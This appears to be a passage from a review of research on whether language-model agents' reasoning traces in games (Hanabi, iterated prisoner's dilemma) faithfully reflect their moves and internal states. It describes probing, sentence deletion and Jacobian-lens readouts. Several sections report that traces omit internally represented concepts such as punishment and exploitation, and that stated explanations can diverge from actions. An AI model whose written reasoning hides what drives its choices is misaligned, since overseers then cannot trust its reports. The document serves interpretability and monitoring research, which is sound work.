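No published study appears to have checked both links in a fully cooperative game, but several include parts of what such a check would need. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), agents that cook together fill in separate fields called "Analysis", "Say" and "Plan", so a researcher could compare the plan with both the private analysis and what the partner heard. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tests whether the player who receives a hint can infer the reason for it. Scores on this test correlated with game performance at 0.76, though more capable models may do better at both. The test does not measure whether the hinter's trace matched its own move.

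*CollabBench* (2026) comes closer by using a model judge to check whether simulated players' actions in a cooking game and a household game match their stated reasoning. The judge reads a game in segments and rates the severity of each mismatch from 1 to 5. The final score subtracts penalties for the mismatches in total and for the worst one, then adds credit for the number of reasoning steps. Two players with identical mismatches can score differently if one game lasts longer, so the score is not a mismatch rate. *CollabBench* uses it to choose which simulated players to keep, and combines it with a score for how well the reasoning fits the player's assigned personality.

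The closest data come from Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues don't say how often their agents passed over the move they had rated highest, but anyone could count this in the 1,520 games they released, which include the full prompts and replies. The count would need careful interpretation, because the scaffolds that put the ratings first let an agent change its mind while writing its reasons, so a mismatch might mean that the reasoning influenced the move.

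Their logs also contain a mistake that a consistency check would miss. With the green stack at 2, a model played a green 5 and wrote that this would add three points. The prompt had said that stacks must be built in order, so the team lost a life. The move follows from the premise that a stack can skip numbers, so the mistake can only be found by checking that premise against the rules.

In Hanabi, a two-link test could have the agent write down the possible identities of one of its cards, the chance that the card is playable, the lowest chance at which it would play the card, and its decision. Suppose the card must be the blue 3, the green 3 or the red 1, with two, one and one copies unseen, and only the 3s are playable. The chance that it is playable is then 0.75. A program can check the list of identities against the hints, recompute the 0.75, compare it with the agent's threshold of,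 say, 0.7, and check that the decision matches the move played. Because the agent chooses the threshold, a contradiction would be harder to dismiss as disagreement with a rule that the prompt imposed.

Even then, the test could misclassify good judgement as bad reasoning. Suppose the team has 15 points and one life left. Under the published rules, playing the card gives the team 16 points with probability 0.75 and zero otherwise. Ignoring later turns, that averages 12 points, while a safe move keeps the 15. An agent that declined to play would violate its threshold but help its team. The format would need a line where the agent records any exception before it decides.

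Haiku tended to be cautious in poker, but that tendency may not appear in Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick often played cards it knew too little about and quickly ran out of lives, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had one life left. Both the models and the game differ from the poker study, so testing Haiku on Hanabi would be the simplest way to find out which difference matters.

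## Comparing the trace with the model's internal states

A game log contains only text and moves, so researchers can't use it to check what the model computed while writing. If the model's weights are public, they can run it themselves and inspect that computation. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube did this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It played 250 games against simple programs in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players face the dilemma repeatedly. The results apply only indirectly to team games, because the opponents were programs and the prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game.

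### The game and its best moves

In each round, both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompt lists these payoffs and the moves from the last ten rounds. It also gives a 70% chance of another round, although every game lasts 30 rounds. It includes an instruction to think step by step about what the opponent will probably do and which action best serves the model's own long-run interest.

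The model played 50 games against each of five programs. One always cooperates, one always defects and one picks at random. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the model defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The prompt doesn't name the game or the program.

Against the first three programs, the model's moves have no effect on what its opponent does later, so defecting is always best. Against tit-for-tat, the expected totals from the first round are

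$\text{always cooperate: } \dfrac{3}{1-0.7} = 10$

$\text{alternate, defecting first: } \dfrac{5}{1-0.7^2} \approx 9.8$

$\text{always defect: } 5 + \dfrac{0.7 \times 1}{1-0.7} \approx 7.3$.

Cooperation yields a slightly higher total than alternation, but would yield a lower one if the chance of another round fell below two thirds. Constant defection reduces the total by more than a quarter. Even after a run of mutual defection, returning to cooperation is worth 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, while continuing to defect is worth about 3.3.

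### Asking for the belief and the move after every sentence

The researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, ended the thinking stage, and forced the model to answer a multiple-choice question about either which of the five types its opponent was or whether to cooperate or defect. They used the probabilities of the answer options to track both the model's belief about its opponent and its intended move through the trace, whereas a truncation test usually tracks only the answer.

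In round 14 of one game against the program that always cooperates, the model restated the prompt for the first ten sentences and leaned towards cooperation. The probability it gave to the correct opponent began to rise at sentence 11, when it started to generalise from the history. This probability swung up and down as the model reread the rounds, then settled around sentence 34, about halfway through the trace, where the model noted that the opponent had cooperated whatever the model chose. The probability of defecting rose sharply within about five more sentences and stayed high.

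Beliefs settled earlier when the opponent was easy to identify. They settled at a median of 29% of the way through the trace for the program that always defects, 40% for the one that always cooperates, 67% for the random one, 82% for grim trigger and 88% for tit-for-tat. The intended move settled at a median of 98%, much later than in the grid world of Okcu and colleagues, where the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) likewise found that models reach a final answer well before they finish writing. Part of the difference may come from the definition of settling, which requires the probability to stay at its final value. In the round-14 example, the model already favoured defection soon after the midpoint.

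Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the intended move better than the other way around, for every opponent and delay tested. This is consistent with beliefs guiding moves, but timing alone can't establish that. A sentence about the opponent's record could raise the belief first and later encourage defection independently of the belief.

### More defection against every opponent

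The table compares the forced answers before any reasoning with those after the complete trace.

| Opponent | Best move | Opponent identified, before and after | Probability of best move, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 2%, then 88% | 0.27, then 0.83 |
| Always defects | Defect | 91%, then 96% | 0.34, then 0.94 |
| Random | Defect | 0%, then 26% | 0.32, then 0.87 |
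| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect | 10%, then 21% | 0.41, then 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 49%, then 51% | 0.71, then 0.35 |

Reasoning improved the forced choice against four opponents and made it worse against tit-for-tat. The high starting value of 0.71 against tit-for-tat reflected a general lean towards cooperation rather than skill. Before reasoning, the model gave defection a probability of about 0.3 against tit-for-tat and against each of the three programs that ignore its moves. After reasoning, that probability was 0.65 against tit-for-tat and between 0.83 and 0.94 against the other three. The trace therefore helped the model distinguish tit-for-tat a little, but this effect was much smaller than the general shift towards defection.

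The model could benefit from that shift without identifying its opponent. It rarely recognised the random program but usually chose the best move against it, defection, because that is also the safest choice against an unknown opponent. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) describes a similar case in noughts and crosses, a purely competitive game, where a model misstated which squares were full but still chose an optimal move.

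Against grim trigger, a model can choose the best move in almost every round and still earn few points. A model that defected in every round would be wrong only in the first, because defection is the best reply once the retaliation has begun. It would choose the best move in 29 of 30 rounds (97%) but earn only 34 points, while constant cooperation would earn 90.

The "before" column comes from a model that had learned to reason before answering but was forced to skip that step. The histories in its prompts came from games played with reasoning, so the column doesn't measure how well the model would have done if it had played whole games without a trace.

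### Correct beliefs that the model abandoned

In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final identification of the opponent was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the trace. In round 10 of one game, the probability it assigned to tit-for-tat twice rose almost to 1 and then collapsed. It recovered around sentence 50 and held until sentence 67, where the trace returned to the model's own defection in round 3. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat had fallen to almost zero, and the probability of defecting was rising.

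The 94.6% is less striking than it looks, because the model picked tit-for-tat in 49% of these rounds before writing anything, and a trace with dozens of sentences gives it many more chances to reach the right answer at some point. The number of correct identifications barely changed between the start and the end of the trace, so about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong during the reasoning as from wrong to right.

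Wrong beliefs therefore explain only part of the fall in cooperation, because reasoning also led the model to defect against an opponent it had recognised. If the model had always cooperated when it correctly named tit-for-tat, its overall probability of cooperating would have been at least 0.51, but it was 0.35. So even in those rounds, it gave defection a probability of at least 0.31 on average.

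Tirapongprasert and colleagues call the failure premature commitment, meaning that the model rarely reconsiders a wrong belief once it settles on one. Against tit-for-tat, the term fits the course of a whole game better than a single trace, because within a trace, beliefs settled later than against any other opponent. Sentences expressing confusion became rarer as the rounds went on, whether or not the belief was right. The average probability given to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

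The prompt carries no trace or belief record from one round to the next, so the mistake can persist only through the recorded moves. When the model defects, tit-for-tat copies it, and the history fills with mutual defection. After ten such rounds, the history looks the same whether the opponent is tit-for-tat, grim trigger or a program that always defects. The model cannot tell from it which one it is facing, so a low probability for tit-for-tat may not be an error.

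The model could still test whether its opponent is playing tit-for-tat by cooperating once, then defecting in the next round while it watches the reply. If the opponent keeps defecting, the model loses 1 point. If the opponent is tit-for-tat, the model gets 0, then 5, and can then restore cooperation, for a total of 0.7 × 5 + 0.49 × 7 ≈ 6.9 instead of 3.3. The test is worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 22%, but an agent that treats its best guess as certain will never run it.

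### Removing a sentence

The second method tests whether the text of the trace affects what follows. The researchers deleted one sentence, kept the rest and measured how far the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the next token with and without the deleted sentence, the size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \dfrac{p(x)}{q(x)}$.

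If deleting a sentence changes the next word's probabilities from 0.8 for "always" and 0.2 for "usually" to 0.5 for each, the divergence is about 0.19. It would be 0 if the deletion changed nothing. Deleting a sentence affects its neighbours most, so the researchers counted two sentences as linked only if the effect was at least eight times the average for pairs the same distance apart in that round.

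The links showed that most traces had the three parts mentioned earlier: history, opponent and payoffs. Identifying the opponent's strategy took up about 31% of the trace against the easiest opponents and half that share against ambiguous ones. With ambiguous opponents, backtracking and reciting old rounds grew to about half the trace by the end of the game, pushing the other calculations towards the end of the trace.

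This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the text and saw the predictions change, but it only shows how one sentence influences the wording of others. They kept the later sentences as written, so the test doesn't show what the model would have written without the deleted sentence, or whether it would have made a different move. Repetition is also a problem, since in the round-14 example several separate readings of the history supported the same belief.

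Small influences are also easy to miss this way. Macar and colleagues gave a model of the same type exam questions with a hint, then added parts of the resulting traces to prompts without the hint. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. A tendency to defect could build up across a trace in the same way.

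### How the Jacobian lens works

The first two methods can only detect ideas that appear in the trace or in a forced answer. To look for others, the researchers decoded the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. The model has 48 layers, and each one adds to the residual stream, a long list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every token it could write next.

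The logit lens, an older method, applies this final conversion to a middle layer as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first estimates what those layers usually do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives it as

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{readout} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,t})\big)$.

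Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The derivative measures how a small change there would alter the final state at the same token or a later one, $t'$, and the average runs over many texts and positions. The norm rescales the result, and $W_U$ converts it into token scores. Suppose small changes in a certain direction at layer 24 usually make "punish" more likely later. When the model's state lies far along that direction, the lens ranks "punish" highly, even if the next word is "the".

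*Silent Alarm* (2026) describes a readout as content that the model could put into words, which is different from a prediction of the next word. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a readout mainly reflects a few concepts in nearby text, so a word that appears in it is weak evidence of a long-range plan.

According to the survey, the lens shows only single tokens and works best in the middle layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier layers give noisy results, and later ones mostly repeat the output. Tirapongprasert and colleagues rely partly on early layers, including layer 8, which is 17% of the way through their model. If the useful range is similar in that model, the readouts from those early layers deserve little weight.

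### Concepts missing from the trace

The researchers recorded the 20 highest-ranked tokens at each position and counted words from seven families. The table gives the share of rounds in which words from a family appeared in the readout but not in the trace.

| Family | Some of the words counted | Found by the lens, missing from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Being a victim | vulnerable, sucker, naive | 96.9% |
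| Exploitation | exploit, exploited | 73.9% |
| Punishment | punish, retaliate, vengeance | 70.6% |
| Giving up | forever, permanent | 68.3% |
| Hedging | unlikely, confused, stuck | 47.4% |
| Risk | gamble, betray, risky | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity | mirror, mutual, forgive | 2.4% |

Punishment and exploitation are both important in this game, so their absence from the trace in more than 70% of rounds suggests that the trace is incomplete. But the count relies on a list of exact words, so it would miss a model that describes being exploited by writing "I would get 0 while they get 5".

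The other half of the count is lenient, because one match among 20 tokens, at any position in a long trace, seems to be enough to count a family as present. Tirapongprasert and colleagues report no comparison with unrelated words, such as names of foods, which would show how often a family appears by chance.

Differences between opponents are better evidence, because chance matches should be about equally common against all of them. Words for exploitation appeared in 25% of trace segments against the random program and 23% against the one that always cooperates, but in 14% against the one that always defects. This makes sense, because a player can't exploit an opponent that never cooperates.

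The pattern for words about punishment is less clear. They appeared in 70% of segments against tit-for-tat and 68% against grim trigger, the two programs that retaliate. But they were most common, at 74%, against the random program, which never reacts. The researchers suggest that its unpredictability provokes thoughts of punishment. A history that mixes cooperation and defection might also be enough to prompt such words, whatever the model believes about its opponent.

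In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, the lens ranked "exploit" and related words highly 605 tokens before "exploit" appeared in the trace. The model briefly considered tit-for-tat, then turned to the risk of punishment and exploitation, and finally defected. The lens picked up this concern early, but it also appeared in the trace later, so the example doesn't show a hidden motive.

### Whether a decoded concept affects the move

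Tirapongprasert and colleagues decoded these concepts but did not alter them, so they did not test whether the concepts influenced the model's moves. The model may have defected because its internal state represented punishment, or the same history may have separately caused both the representation and the defection. Other studies have altered the concepts they decoded, with mixed results.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used the Jacobian lens on agents that gave up a correct answer when scripted peers all gave the same wrong one. Each question depended on an intermediate fact that nobody stated, such as the country in "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Agents that gave in often still represented this fact, when measured against an unrelated control. In Qwen3.5-4B, strengthening the fact internally made the original answer the most likely one in 41%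 of cases, compared with 8% for strengthening the control. Strengthening the fact had no effect in Gemma-4-E4B, although the fact was about as readable there as in a larger Qwen model where strengthening it did have an effect. Ni and Zou conclude that a model can represent a premise without believing it.

Changing a model's internal state can change its move in the prisoner's dilemma. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, used the same payoffs with Llama-3-8B. They found a direction in the residual stream, and setting the model's position along it to different values at one token in one layer moved the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925. But when they repeated the search with new prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction that had little effect when they set it in the same way.

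The logit-lens results show that a reading taken before the last layer can be misleading. Near the end of the network, the lens gave cooperation a probability of 0.95, but at the last layer this fell to 0.39 and defection became more likely.

The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" also affected the models' choices. Three larger models cooperated in every round when asked for a move without reasoning. When the researchers disguised the game and relabelled the moves "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the original words, so their model's initial lean towards cooperation may have been partly a response to the word "Cooperate".

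Changing a model's internal states can also affect its explanations and its actions differently. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) altered the internal states of Qwen 2.5-7B to make it more forgiving. In a game where it could send money to a partner who had betrayed it, its explanations sounded more forgiving, but it sent less money, describing small amounts as a cautious way to rebuild trust. Measuring only the explanations would have suggested that the change had worked.

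The same approach could test whether the concept of punishment influences the model's move. An experimenter could start from the point in round 10 where the model abandons its correct belief, then remove the direction for "punish" from the residual stream in one set of runs and an unrelated direction of the same size in another. If defection falls only in the first set, the concept influenced the move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues propose a similar experiment. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) has shown that altering internal features can change how often agents defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

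### One model and five fixed opponents

All the main results come from a single model of moderate size, which learned to reason by imitating a larger one. Models trained differently may settle on beliefs at other points or lean less towards defection.

The forced questions may also have introduced some of the beliefs they were meant to measure. The model sees the list of five strategies only in the question about its opponent, not in the game prompt. A model that had noticed only that its opponent "usually cooperates" still had to choose one of the five, so its answer may be more definite than any belief it was using to pick a move. Letting the model describe its opponent in its own words at a sample of the same points would show how often this happens.

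*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* points out that fixed opponents present every model with the same behaviour and prevent an adapting opponent from confusing the results. They also give the belief question a correct answer. A real partner may change its strategy in response to the agent, and two language models may revise their views of each other at the same time, so there may be no stable type to identify.

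The drift towards defection can't carry over directly to a fully cooperative game, but agents still have to interpret their partners' actions. In Hanabi, a colour hint may mean "play this card" or "keep this card", and researchers could apply the same probe after each sentence to find out which meaning the agent favours and which move it would make. An agent that misread the hint could set off a similar spiral, because its partner would see it play the wrong card and might start to hint differently.
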